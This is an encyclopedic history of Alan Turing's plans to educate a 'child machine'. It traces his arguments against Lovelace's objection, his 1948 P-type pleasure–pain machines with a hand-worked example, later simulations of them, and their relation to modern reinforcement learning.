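# Turing's child machine and the early plans to educate learning machines

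## Programs, computers and the objection that machines only do as they are told

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) proposed making a machine with the abilities of an adult mind by programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming the adult mind directly. He guessed that educating this child machine, as he called it, would take about as much work as educating a human child.

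Turing (1950) proposed the child machine in the last part of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper best known for its "imitation game", in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by typed conversation. He had been writing about machines that learn since 1946, and for most of that time he had been arguing against the standing objection that computers do only what people tell them to do. The strength of that objection depends on what it means to tell a computer something.

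### Instructions that are also numbers

In the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. They worked with paper, a desk calculator and a book of rules that they had no authority to depart from. Turing described the electronic computer as a copy of this arrangement, with three parts. The store takes the place of the paper. The executive unit carries out single operations, such as adding two numbers. The control takes the instructions in order and sets the executive unit to work on each. The store also holds the book of rules, in the form of a table of instructions, and programming the machine to do a job means putting the right table into it.

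One of Turing's sample instructions tells the machine to add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302, and to put the result back in 4302. In the machine this would be coded as 6809430217, where the first eight digits are the two positions and 17 means "add". Other instructions send the control to a different place in the table, sometimes only if a certain position holds zero, so that the machine can repeat a few steps until some condition is met. Turing compared this to a household errand. A mother who wants Tommy to ask at the cobbler's every morning whether her shoes are ready can tell him afresh each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall that tells him to call for the shoes and to destroy the notice once he has them.

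Since the instruction is a string of ten digits, the machine can do arithmetic on it. Adding 1,000,000 to 6809430217 gives 6810430217, an instruction to fetch the number from the next position along. Changing the last two digits makes the machine perform a different operation. Max Newman, the mathematician who later brought Turing to Manchester University, listed "a storage for numbers (which may also be orders)" among the essential parts of a computer; Copeland, who edited Turing's main papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), quotes the remark. A machine that stores its instructions in this way is called a stored-program computer. On some early machines, operators set up the program with plugs and switches, so the adder could not change it.

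Turing worked out the theory behind this in 1936, before the hardware existed, while studying the logical problem of whether there is a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement is provable. He made "definite method" exact by imagining a machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one at a time, with a finite "table of behaviour" that fixes every move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, such a table is the equivalent of a modern computer program. Each table defines a different machine. Turing then showed how to construct a table for a universal machine, which reads the table of any other machine and does what that machine would have done. Making it imitate a more complicated machine takes a longer description on the tape but no change to the universal machine itself.

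Turing regarded the electronic computers of the 1940s as practical versions of the universal machine, with a large store instead of an endless tape. If a machine that works by definite steps can learn, then a general-purpose computer with enough memory and the right instructions can do the same, perhaps more slowly, so nobody needs to build special equipment to study learning. He used this argument at least twice, in 1946 to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and in 1950 in reply to Ada Lovelace's objection.

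### Lovelace's sentence and Hartree's comment on it

In 1843 Ada Lovelace, a countess, published *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, her English translation of an article by the Italian engineer Menabrea. The Analytical Engine was a mechanical general-purpose computer that Babbage designed but never finished. In her notes to the translation, Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing quoted these remarks as "Lady Lovelace's objection".

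*Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints her original wording, which is a little stronger ("no pretensions whatever") and follows a warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. People who repeat the objection usually have her claim that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order, but Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" is not hers. The footnote is fair but barely weakens the objection, because her sentence about originating already sets a limit. It does highlight that she was describing one engine, not every possible machine.

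Turing seems to have met Lovelace's passage through Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computer pioneer. Hartree disliked the phrase "electronic brain", which was common in newspapers in the autumn of 1946. The *Press*'s *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), a New Zealand report of a speech by Admiral Mountbatten, says he announced a "revolution of the mind". A few days later Hartree protested in a letter to *The Times*, quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". He repeated the point in a 1949 book, writing that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. He added that he had since found Lovelace had made the same point a century earlier.

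But Hartree added that none of this ruled out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or in which one could set up a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called the question of whether this was possible in principle stimulating and exciting, but the machines built or planned so far did not seem to him to have this property. Turing quoted the comment in full and said he was "in thorough agreement" with it.

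Hartree and Turing were closer on the logic than their quarrel over "brains" suggests. They disagreed about the machines already being designed. Turing argued that if any machine working in definite steps could learn, Babbage's engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed, and so the engine "in a sense" had the ability to learn all along. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on some such machine being able to learn, and it doesn't show what the instructions would be. Later in the same paper, Turing gives another reply, based on what happens when someone teaches a machine. The two men also wanted computers for different purposes. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree was interested in physics, logistics, energy and warfare, and Turing in biology and cognition.

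Hartree's "conditioned reflex" came from physiology. Ivan Pavlov had found that if he repeatedly gave a dog a signal just before feeding it, the dog would come to salivate at the signal alone, as it already did at food. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn from consequences. He shut hungry cats in boxes that a latch or loop would open, with food outside, and found that over many trials they got out faster and faster. His "law of effect" of 1911 was that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. He later came to think that punishment weakens a habit much less than reward strengthens one. In the 1930s B. F. Skinner replaced satisfaction with something an observer can count, defining a reinforcer as any event that makes the act before it more frequent. Turing's definitions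 of 1950 are close to Skinner's. A reward signal raises the probability that the events leading up to it will recur, a punishment signal lowers it, and neither requires the machine to feel anything.

### The letter to Ross Ashby

From 1945 Turing worked at the National Physical Laboratory near London, where he designed a computer called the ACE (Automatic Computing Engine). Turing (1946) wrote about it to W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist with a theory of how nervous systems adapt. In this letter, their first known contact, Turing admitted that he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing.

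Turing wrote in the letter that people would at first use the ACE "in an entirely disciplined manner", similar to the reflex action of the lower centres of the nervous system. A machine used this way is uncritical when anything goes wrong and has no originality. Hartree could have agreed with the letter up to this point. But Turing added that nothing in the ACE's construction required people to use it this way. It could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" as Ashby had described, and Turing hoped to make it do so.

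Ashby used the phrase for a specific mechanism, which Greif (2018) describes in *The Action of the Brain*. When a change in the surroundings pushes some quantity in the system beyond its stable range, the system jumps at random to a new internal arrangement, and it keeps jumping until the quantities settle down. Ashby took this pattern of random variation followed by selection from Darwin. Turing adopted the trying and rejecting but was less interested in the surroundings. On Greif's reading, he treated a learning system as self-contained, with a few channels in and out, and its environment as mostly input from the experimenter, which makes the experimenter something like a teacher.

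The letter also contains the first of Turing's two uses of the universal machine. Ashby wanted to build special apparatus, but Turing advised him to run his experiments on the ACE because, with suitable instructions stored in its memory, it could model any other machine. The brain might work by growing new connections between nerve cells, but the ACE could model that growth by changing only the stored data, without any rewiring. At worst, it would run somewhat slower than a purpose-built machine. Ashby built his apparatus anyway and named it the homeostat. In a later letter, which the Archives Hub summarises, he told Turing that the ACE could probably imitate it.

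Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, argues from the dates that, of these two correspondents, Hartree was the one who turned Turing towards learning. Turing had written about machine intelligence since late 1945, but no mention of learning survives from before November 1946. On 7 November, the *Daily Telegraph* published interviews with Turing and Hartree. Hartree insisted that the machine would always require a great deal of thought from its operator, and he warned that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Turing expected that asking a machine a question would become as easy as asking a man, possibly within thirty years.

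The coincidence is real, but Ashby's ideas about adaptation by trial and error reached Turing at about the same time. Turing's phrase "I have been hoping" also suggests that his wish predated both men's influence. Hartree's influence is easier to see in the structure of what Turing said next, which starts from Hartree's complaint.

### The lecture of 20 February 1947

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Copeland, who prints the typescript, believes it to be the earliest public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Most of the lecture concerns memory, arithmetic and the organisation of the work. Near the end Turing discussed the claim that computers can do only what people instruct them to do, without attributing it to anyone.

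Turing agreed that machines only do as they are told, in the sense that a machine that does something else has made a mistake. He also agreed that the builders meant to treat their machines at first as slaves, giving them only jobs planned in such detail that the user understands in principle what is going on throughout. But he asked whether machines always had to be used that way. He imagined a machine whose initial instruction tables could modify themselves when there was good reason. After the machine had run for some time, the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" and still be doing worthwhile calculations. They might even produce the results that people originally wanted, but much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this when the first instructions went in. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who has learned a great deal from his master but has gone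 well beyond that teaching by his own efforts. In that case, he felt obliged to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

Every step the machine takes still follows from some instruction, so on Hartree's terms it has done as its operators told it. Turing asks instead whether the person who wrote the instructions foresaw where they would lead. A lack of foresight isn't enough to show intelligence, since nobody foresees the digits of a long multiplication either, and nobody calls the multiplier intelligent for producing them. In Turing's simile of the pupil, the unforeseen part must also be an improvement.

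Turing knew that he had no method for getting a machine to improve itself. He thought it would probably be easy to write tables that let the ACE beat an average chess player, but he would not consider the victory very significant. He wanted "a machine that can learn from experience." The machine's ability to alter its own instructions provided the mechanism, but he added that this "does not get us very far". A program that can change itself also needs some way of telling good changes from bad ones. In his letter to Ashby, Turing had suggested trying and rejecting changes, but he had not said who or what would reject them.

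Memory was the other obstacle. The ACE was to hold about 200,000 binary digits (noughts and ones), which Turing compared to the memory of a minnow. He estimated the human brain's capacity at about ten thousand million digits, but thought most of it was probably used for visual impressions and other wasteful purposes. He therefore thought a few million digits might be enough for real progress in a narrow field such as chess, though that was still more than ten times the ACE's planned capacity.

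Turing closed with a plea for "fair play for the machines", in answer to an objection from logic. In certain logical systems, no mechanical test can sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for the task must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would keep looking for new methods and eventually find the answer. Turing replied that the machine should be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and their colleagues overlook these mistakes and give them another chance. He argued that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a fallible machine might show. He had accepted a similar trade-off in his original proposal for the ACE, where he thought a machine might display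 intelligence at chess at the risk of occasional serious mistakes.

Turing thought fair play also meant educating the machine. A mathematician goes through a long training, which Turing thought was not unlike putting instruction tables into a machine, so it would be unreasonable to expect a machine to build up a great many tables by itself. No man, he said, "adds very much to the body of knowledge", and he saw no reason to expect more of a machine. The machine needs contact with human beings so that it can adapt to their standards, and chess might suit this purpose because the opponent's moves provide the contact automatically. This argument is a little at odds with his comparison, earlier in the talk, of the machine to a pupil who added much more than his master had taught him. Turing wanted to treat unforeseen progress as the sign of intelligence, but he also wanted to excuse the machine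 from making much of it.

Turing had been writing programs for the ACE for well over a year, but he could not test any of this because the laboratory had hardly begun to build the machine. In July 1947 the laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, explained in a letter why Turing was to have a year's leave. Darwin wrote that the plans so far had covered work equivalent to that of the lower parts of the brain, and that Turing now wanted to see what a machine could do for the higher parts: "could a machine be made that could learn by experience?" Darwin thought this work was theoretical and better done elsewhere, and Turing left for Cambridge in the autumn.

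## The 1948 report and its machine trained by pleasure and pain

Turing spent his year in Cambridge on the question Darwin had described, and in the summer of 1948 he wrote up the results for the National Physical Laboratory as *Intelligent Machinery*. By then he had resigned from the laboratory to join Newman in Manchester. He was nervous about how his superiors would take the report, and Donald Michie, who had worked under Newman during the war, remembered him saying, "A bit thin for a year's time off!" Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication. Copeland, who prints the text, calls it the first manifesto of artificial intelligence.

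One objection Turing answered in the report, similar to Hartree's, was that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects the intelligence of its creator. He compared this to crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, and he would have had a broad idea of what the pupil might do, but he would not claim results that he had never communicated. In 1947 Turing had used the pupil only as a comparison, but in the 1948 report he tried to work out what educating a machine would consist of, and he trained one on paper.

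### Interference and the infant cortex

Turing's general word for teaching was "interference", by which he meant any outside influence that changes how a machine behaves. At one extreme is "screwdriver interference", which means replacing the machine's parts. At the other is "paper interference", which means only giving the machine information. Since a universal machine can imitate any other, giving it information can change its behavior in any way that replacing its parts could, and Turing mostly left screwdriver interference out of the discussion.

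Turing was also stricter than in 1947 about describing machines as altering themselves. He defined a machine as the rule that leads from each of its states to the next, and such a rule cannot change over time. He therefore called talk of a machine modifying itself "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one, and kept the expression for cases like the ACE rewriting its own instruction tables.

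Turing saw people as machines subject to a great deal of interference. Other people talk to them, teachers deliberately try to change them, and everything they see and hear affects them in some way. A man comes close to being a machine without interference only when he concentrates, and even then earlier interference largely determines what he does. A university graduate has had twenty years of interference, which has given him many standard routines that he can vary and combine. Turing thought it "quite unfair" to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with the graduate. He proposed that anyone who wants to follow the human model closely should start with a machine that can do very little and does not yet respond reliably to orders. The teacher would then interfere with it, "mimicking education", until it reacted in definite ways to certain commands.

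Turing considered building a machine copy of a whole man, with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would put ordinary citizens in some danger, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He called this the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead a brain with at most sight, speech and hearing, working on tasks that need little contact with the outside world. Games and cryptography suited it best, and translation and mathematics less well. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive achievement, but it seemed to depend too much on the senses and on moving about.

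Turing's model for the untaught brain was the infant's cortex, the brain's outer layer. Some parts of the brain are fixed circuits for specific jobs, such as breathing, sneezing or following a moving object with the eyes, but Turing thought that intellectual activities were too varied to work this way. The French and the English speak differently because the language areas of their brains had different training, not because those areas developed differently. He concluded that large parts of the cortex have no settled function at first, that their effect in infancy is slight and uncoordinated, and that childhood training gives them their adult form. The infant's cortex would then be an "unorganised machine", his loose term for a machine put together largely at random from standard components.

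He also found the idea genetically satisfactory. A few simple genes could produce a random tangle of similar cells, whereas the centre that controls breathing would need much more elaborate ones. He did not conclude that intelligent species evolve easily, because a wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation would gain nothing from it with nobody to organise it. The mutation might be useful only among "parrot-like wolves", which could already speak and so could pass information from one generation to the next. *Unorganized machines and the brain*, a web page about Turing's networks, gives a more recent version of the genetic argument, that DNA cannot store enough information to specify the position and connections of every nerve cell.

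Turing's argument from French and English is weaker than he made it. Training decides which language a child speaks, but this would also be true if the brain had an elaborate inborn organ for acquiring languages. His argument from storage rules out a complete wiring list, but not a compact plan.

Turing suspected that training might turn the cortex into a universal machine "or something like it". An adult who was literally a universal machine would obey any order given in suitable language, have no common sense, and sink into a coma when the orders ran out. "Creatures not unlike this can really be found", he wrote, though most people behave very differently much of the time. He still thought the resemblance was great enough that the step from unorganised infant to universal machine should be understood first, and he made this the aim of his experiments.

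He gave two kinds of random network as examples. In an A-type machine, each unit holds 0 or 1 and takes its two inputs from randomly chosen units. At every tick of a central clock, it multiplies the two inputs and subtracts the result from 1, an operation called NAND, so it becomes 0 only when both inputs were 1. A B-type machine has a small switch in every connection, made from the same units, which either inverts the signal or blocks it by sending a constant 1. A teacher could organise the network by setting the switches. Turing claimed, without giving a proof, that a big enough B-type with the right settings would do any job and could even become a universal machine. The claim is false for the machine he defined. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, point out that no B-type can compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two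 inputs is 1. Teuscher and Sanchez, in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, attribute this to the switches, because a unit and its two switches together act as an OR gate, and OR gates alone cannot make every logical function. Putting two switches in each connection fixes the problem.

### Pleasure, pain and an incomplete table

Turing did not train any of these networks. A teacher would need two extra inputs for every connection, and training a network with pencil and paper was too much work. He thought it would be more impressive to organise a machine through very few inputs. Since the training of a child "depends largely on a system of rewards and punishments", he tried to use only two, one for pleasure and one for pain.

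Turing called any unorganised machine of this sort a "pleasure–pain system" and divided its state into two parts. The "character" is the part we naturally think of as the machine itself, so we say the machine has changed when its character changes. The "situation" is the machine's passing state. Pleasure tends to fix the character, and pain tends to disrupt it. If the teacher gives pain when the behaviour is wrong and pleasure when it is particularly right, the teacher may hope that the character settles into the desired one.

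Turing worked out one system of this kind in detail, the P-type machine. Proudfoot (2017) describes it as a Turing machine (Turing's symbol-reading machine of 1936) whose program is initially incomplete. In its basic form, it has no tape.

1. The machine is always in one of N numbered situations. Its character is a table with one line for each.
2. Each line gives the machine something to do. This may be an act that the teacher can see, a change to a hidden memory unit, or both.
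3. From situation s, the machine goes to the situation whose number is the remainder when N divides 2s ("alternative 0") or 2s + 1 ("alternative 1"). A remainder of nought means situation N.
4. The builder decides, line by line, what will select the alternative. It may be a memory unit, a "sense line" that carries a 0 or 1 from outside, or an entry that pleasure and pain can change.
5. A changeable entry is uncertain (U), tentative (T0 or T1) or definite (D0 or D1). When the machine reaches an uncertain entry, it draws 0 or 1 at random, follows that alternative, and records the digit as tentative. On later visits it follows the recorded digit.
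6. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry definite. A pain signal makes every tentative entry uncertain again.

Turing suggested writing the tentative entries in pencil and the definite ones in ink. He gave no reason for the doubling rule, but it gives every situation two possible successors and two possible predecessors. The sense lines let the teacher communicate "unemotionally", by which Turing meant without pleasure or pain. A signal on a sense line can affect the machine's behaviour but does not change the table.

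The P-type's rules are stricter than Turing's general description of a pleasure–pain system, in which pain is supposed to unsettle even features that had become fixed. Pain in the P-type erases only pencil entries, so an entry that the teacher has once rewarded stays in ink permanently.

### Five situations, worked by hand

Turing illustrated the rules with a machine of five situations, one memory unit and one sense line. Under the doubling rule, situation 3 can lead to situation 1 or 2, because 2s is 6 and 2s + 1 is 7, which leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 5.

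| Situation | Next, if 0 | Next, if 1 | What selects | Visible act | Memory unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | changeable entry | A | |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | changeable entry | B | becomes 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | changeable entry | B | |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | sense line | A | becomes 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | memory unit | C | |

All three changeable entries begin as uncertain, and the machine starts in situation 3.

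| Step | Situation | Act | What selects | Digit | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | uncertain, random draw | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | uncertain, random draw | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | tentative | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | tentative | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | B | tentative | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | A | tentative | 1 | 3 |
| 7 (pain) | 3 | B | tentative | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | A | uncertain, random draw | 0 | 2 |
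| 9 | 2 | B | uncertain, random draw | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | A | sense line | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | A | sense line | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | A | sense line | 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 3 | B | uncertain, random draw | 1 | 2 |
| 14 | 2 | B | tentative | 0 | 4 |

Two random draws trap the machine in a cycle between situations 3 and 1, so a teacher who can see only the acts sees BABAB and so on. At the seventh step the teacher gives one pain signal, which erases both pencil entries. The machine moves on to situation 1 as before, but now it has to draw again, and it draws 0, which breaks the cycle. Later the teacher holds the machine in situation 4 by keeping the sense line at 1, and releases it by changing the line to 0.

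The pain signal does not indicate what the machine should do instead. By the end of the run, situations 2 and 3 have new tentative entries. If the teacher leaves the sense line at 0, the machine will cycle through situations 4, 3 and 2, showing ABB, until it receives more pain. If the teacher had given pleasure at the seventh step, the machine would have kept producing BABA forever, despite any later pain.

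The printed version of the run is slightly garbled. In Copeland's edition, the row recording what selected each step has thirteen letters for fourteen situations. Every step agrees with Turing's rule if we restore a second U at the start of that row and read the random digits starting from the second digit. A blogger who reworked the first ten steps in *How AI looks like in 1948?* got the same sequence, noticed that it differed from the printed table, and wondered whether the paper had typos.

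### A universal machine on paper

Turing believed that P-type machines could probably be organised into universal machines, but not easily, because their memory units are scattered at random through the table. For his main experiment he gave a larger machine, with about a thousand situations, an orderly memory outside the table. This memory included a ring of 64 squares. The machine could read and change one square at a time, and move right or left around the ring. The digits on the 32 even-numbered squares served as an address, which connected the machine to one of the 2³² binary digits in a main store. The machine had five sense lines, two from the memory and three free for the teacher. It also had three ordinary memory units, and six visible acts besides those that worked the memory. Turing admitted that this arrangement was considerably more organised than an A-type network.

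Turing began by applying pain continuously while varying the three free sense lines. Continuous pain cancels every tentative entry, so the machine makes a new random choice each time it reaches a changeable entry and keeps moving through its table. Turing recorded the visible acts for "some thousands of moments", until he could tell from them which situation the machine was in. He had to name the situations himself because he could not see their numbers. He then applied less pain and found out which situations depended on the sense lines and, with more difficulty, which involved the memory units. At that point he had reconstructed the whole character, with the changeable entries still blank.

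Next, Turing worked out which digits to put in the blanks to turn this particular machine into a universal one, and only then began teaching it. He let the machine wander at random, giving it pleasure when it made the right choice and pain when it made the wrong one. He recommended pain for irrelevant choices too, since otherwise the machine could get stuck in a ring of situations unrelated to the task.

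The finished machine took instructions of 128 digits, each naming four places in the main store. If the digits in the first two places were p and q, the machine put 1 − pq in the third and found its next instruction at the fourth. A single unit in an A-type network performs the same operation, and repeating it enough times can carry out any computation that fits in the store. Turing noted that the ACE would offer rather better facilities.

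The experiment showed that two signals can be enough to turn a machine with a largely blank table into a general-purpose computer. But Turing found his technique "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was not enough like teaching a child. He had mapped the machine, designed the finished version on paper, and then corrected one entry at a time. Since he responded to every choice as the machine made it, there was hardly ever more than one pencil entry for a signal to act on, so pleasure kept the digit and pain made the machine draw again. The machine supplied random guesses and the teacher already had all the answers, which made the process closer to slowly typing in a program than to giving a lesson.

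Copeland and Proudfoot also judge that the experiments failed as a search for "teaching policies", and they remark on how much intelligence the method needed from the trainer. They attribute later researchers' success to connections with adjustable strengths, or something equivalent, which a training procedure can change in small steps until the network gets close to the target. Turing seems not to have considered this. A switch in a B-type network is either open or closed, and a P-type entry can only be 0 or 1, so neither can be adjusted gradually.

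The trained machine also did badly by Turing's own account of intelligence. At the end of the report he argued that whether something seems intelligent depends partly on the observer, because people are not tempted to see intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. He had tried out a version of this with chess. A poor player faced either another poor player or a man working through written rules, and Turing thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which. The man who trained the P-type could predict everything it would do. It was not the kind of pupil Turing had asked for in 1947, one that could go beyond its master.

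Turing had hoped to see a machine that had learned to add go on to use the same routine inside multiplication. He could picture in some detail how this might happen, but he could not experiment on a large enough scale. He also hoped a machine might learn something the way people learn the irregular verbs of a language, by long experience and without being able to state the rules, and he suspected that a P-type with only its scattered memory units might behave that way. He started on methods closer to real education but found the work "altogether too laborious". He proposed to program both the machine and its teacher once electronic computers were running, leave them alone for a good while, and then "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'" to see what progress they had made. The small prototype at Manchester ran its first program in June 1948, just before he wrote the report. But Copeland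 finds that when Turing got access to a computer there, he used it to model biological growth and apparently never simulated a neural network on it.

### Discipline, initiative and the cultural search

Even complete success with the P-type would have given Turing only half of what he wanted, because he held that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. Discipline means reliably doing what one is told, and a universal machine has it in the most extreme form. People cannot communicate properly with a machine that has no discipline. Initiative is whatever else intelligence needs. Turing said that this statement would "have to serve as a definition", and that the task was to discover what initiative consists of in people and then copy it in machines.

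He saw two ways to go about it and thought people should attempt both. The first, which he called the direct method, is to take a fully disciplined computer and try to graft initiative onto it. People would program it to do every kind of job that a machine can do in principle, whether or not this was economical, and let it make more and more of its own choices. Eventually they might be able to program it so that its behaviour followed from a fairly small number of general principles. When these were general enough, interference would no longer be necessary and the machine would have "grown up". The other method is to start with an unorganised machine and try to bring in discipline and initiative together. His P-type experiment started from an unorganised machine but aimed only at discipline, so it did not complete either method.

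Defining initiative by remainder gives an experimenter little to work with, but Turing made it more concrete by saying that problems requiring initiative typically have the form "Find a number n such that…". He thought all problems could be treated this way for the time being. Finding a program for a given job has this form because all possible programs can be numbered. Trying the numbers in turn would be hopeless, since the right one would usually lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. A better way might be to give the machine a system of logic and have it search through proofs until it proves a theorem that contains the solution. Turing called searches by brains "intellectual searches" and compared them with evolution, which he described as a search for combinations of genes with survival value. He thought the success of evolution gave some support to the idea that intellectual activity is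 mainly search.

Turing added a "cultural search". He wrote that a man on his own "does not develop any intellectual power" and must live among other people, absorbing their techniques, for the first twenty years of his life. After that he may do a little research and make a very few discoveries, which he passes on. Turing concluded that the human community as a whole, rather than the individual, carries out the search for new techniques. This expands on his 1947 remark that no man adds very much to the body of knowledge, and it explains why the wolf in his example could do nothing with its new cortex.

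The cultural search is hard to reconcile with the P-type machine Turing had just trained, which could hardly absorb the techniques of a community. A person can learn a ready-made technique from someone else, but pleasure and pain can only make the machine keep or discard what it has already tried. The sense lines might have carried more information, but in the P-type they cannot write anything in the table.

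### Machines built from the report

Several people have since simulated Turing's machines on computers, which he did not have. Copeland and Proudfoot's colleagues Craig and Bruce Webster wrote a simulator for B-type networks in the 1990s. Teuscher and Sanchez simulated a repaired version with 100 units and tried to get it to sort twenty dot patterns, each 16 by 16, into Xs and Os. They bred the networks rather than having a teacher set the switches, starting with a population of 50 and keeping those that classified more patterns correctly. For the first 200 generations they let the wiring evolve with every connection enabled, and afterwards they kept the wiring and changed only the switches. This worked, but in their wider series of experiments they could solve only the simpler problems in a reasonable time. They also found that changing the switches generally failed if the underlying wiring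 was bad, which casts doubt on the idea that education can organise any random network. Teuscher later wrote a book about these machines, *Turing's Connectionism* (2002), and a review of it on the page *Short works* credits Turing with proposing a sort of genetic algorithm to train them.

Experiments with the P-type came later. Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes three projects, beginning with a thesis in 2000. His first P-type controlled a simulated mouse that could smell and touch but not see. The mouse lived in an eight-cornered enclosure with four feeding stations, and to eat it had to follow a scent to the active station and put its nose over it. A control group of 255 mice could smell the food but could not learn, and they failed to survive. Another 255 had P-type controllers. Most of these also failed to learn how to survive, several did marginally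 well, and three did so well that Rouly ran out of time and stopped them at around 20,000 movements. The group's average was 2,870 movements, with a standard deviation of 1,819. Rouly inspected the machine tables of the three successful mice and found that they had learned to stay near the food and not to explore.

Rouly argues that the three lie more than six standard deviations from the average, which is far beyond chance. This isn't a strong argument, because a mouse that once discovers staying by the food can live almost indefinitely, so a single lucky discovery would put it far from the average. The comparison with the control group is better evidence that learning helped, although he does not give that group's lifetimes. In any case, three out of 255 is a poor success rate for a method of education.

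Rouly also put a P-type controller into a robot rodent that had to find its own battery charger, and in 2007 he ran a simulated maze with 30 predator and prey "bugs", each controlled by four P-types working together. He changed the design considerably in all these projects, leaving out the hidden memory units, supplying a library of ready-made behaviours, and defining pleasure as the reduction of a need such as hunger, so that rewards came from the animal's own body instead of a teacher. In some of the mouse trials he gave new mice the tables that earlier ones had learned, out of curiosity, and the mice that received tables from successful predecessors seemed to do better. This was a small cultural search, though he assessed it only informally.

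### How close the P-type comes to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and those followed by reward become more likely. According to the blog post *How AI looks like in 1948?*, the P-type works "pretty much the same" way, with the character table as what researchers now call a policy, the rule that decides what to do in each state. Rouly, more cautiously, calls the similarities "only qualitative", because many reinforcement learners map their internal states onto states of the world and a P-type doesn't. Proudfoot describes pain as cancelling tentative lines of code and pleasure as making them permanent, which makes training a P-type look more like editing a program.

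The P-type machine's training setup is similar to that of modern reinforcement learning. The machine tries things at random, the signal indicates only whether things are going well or badly, and the effect on its behaviour lasts. It even has a crude way of assigning credit to earlier choices when a reward comes late, since the signal acts on every choice that is still tentative. Its learning rule is much further from reinforcement learning. An uncertain entry gives each alternative an even chance. One pleasure signal makes the current choice permanent, even if it succeeded by luck. One pain signal restores the even chance, so the machine is just as likely to repeat the punished choice as to try the other. It keeps no record of how often a choice has turned out well and doesn't estimate future rewards. The rule Turing gave in 1950, which makes events more or less probable, is closer to the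 modern idea than the machine he had trained.

The report could not have guided the people who first built learning machines, because it was not published until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death. C. R. Evans and A. D. J. Robertson of the National Physical Laboratory included it that year in the collection *Key Papers: Cybernetics*. It appeared again in 1969 in *Machine Intelligence 5*, whose editors, Michie among them, wrongly dated it to September 1947. Copeland lists the errors in that printing, two of which changed the description of the P-type. The list of possible entries omitted T1, and an instruction to replace the Us of the character became an instruction to replace its 0s. The 1992 edition of Turing's collected works reproduced the faulty text.

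Copeland and Proudfoot found no sign of the report in the early literature on learning networks. They checked Ashby's 1952 book, the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, and that of Frank Rosenblatt, who invented a trainable network called the perceptron. In 1958 Rosenblatt presented the perceptron at the National Physical Laboratory itself and claimed that only one earlier machine, Ashby's homeostat, had proved capable of spontaneous improvement. Stafford Beer, who was in the audience, objected that Rosenblatt had overlooked the British researcher A. M. Uttley.

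People who knew Turing may have heard about the P-type from him, as Michie evidently heard about the report. Everyone else had only a remark in the 1950 paper that Turing had experimented with a child machine and "succeeded in teaching it a few things". Copeland and Proudfoot think this machine was the P-type. Turing did not describe it, and he added that his teaching method had been too unorthodox for the experiment to count as really successful.

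## The 1950 proposal: a child's mind and a course of education

Turing's remark about his experiment comes from "Learning Machines", the seventh and last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The first six sections are mostly about the imitation game. In the first version of the game, a man and a woman in another room answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

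Turing wanted the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", so he needed some reason to believe that a machine could do well at it. He spent nearly half of the paper answering objections, but his answers did not show how to build such a machine. He admitted at the start of Section 7 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

He offered two analogies instead. The first returns to Lovelace's objection. An idea put into a machine produces a limited response that soon dies away, like the disturbance from a neutron entering an atomic pile below the critical size. In a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "sub-critical", returning on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, but a few could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical"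 too. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton points out in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence* that such a mind must be alert and well stocked with relevant knowledge, which education might supply.

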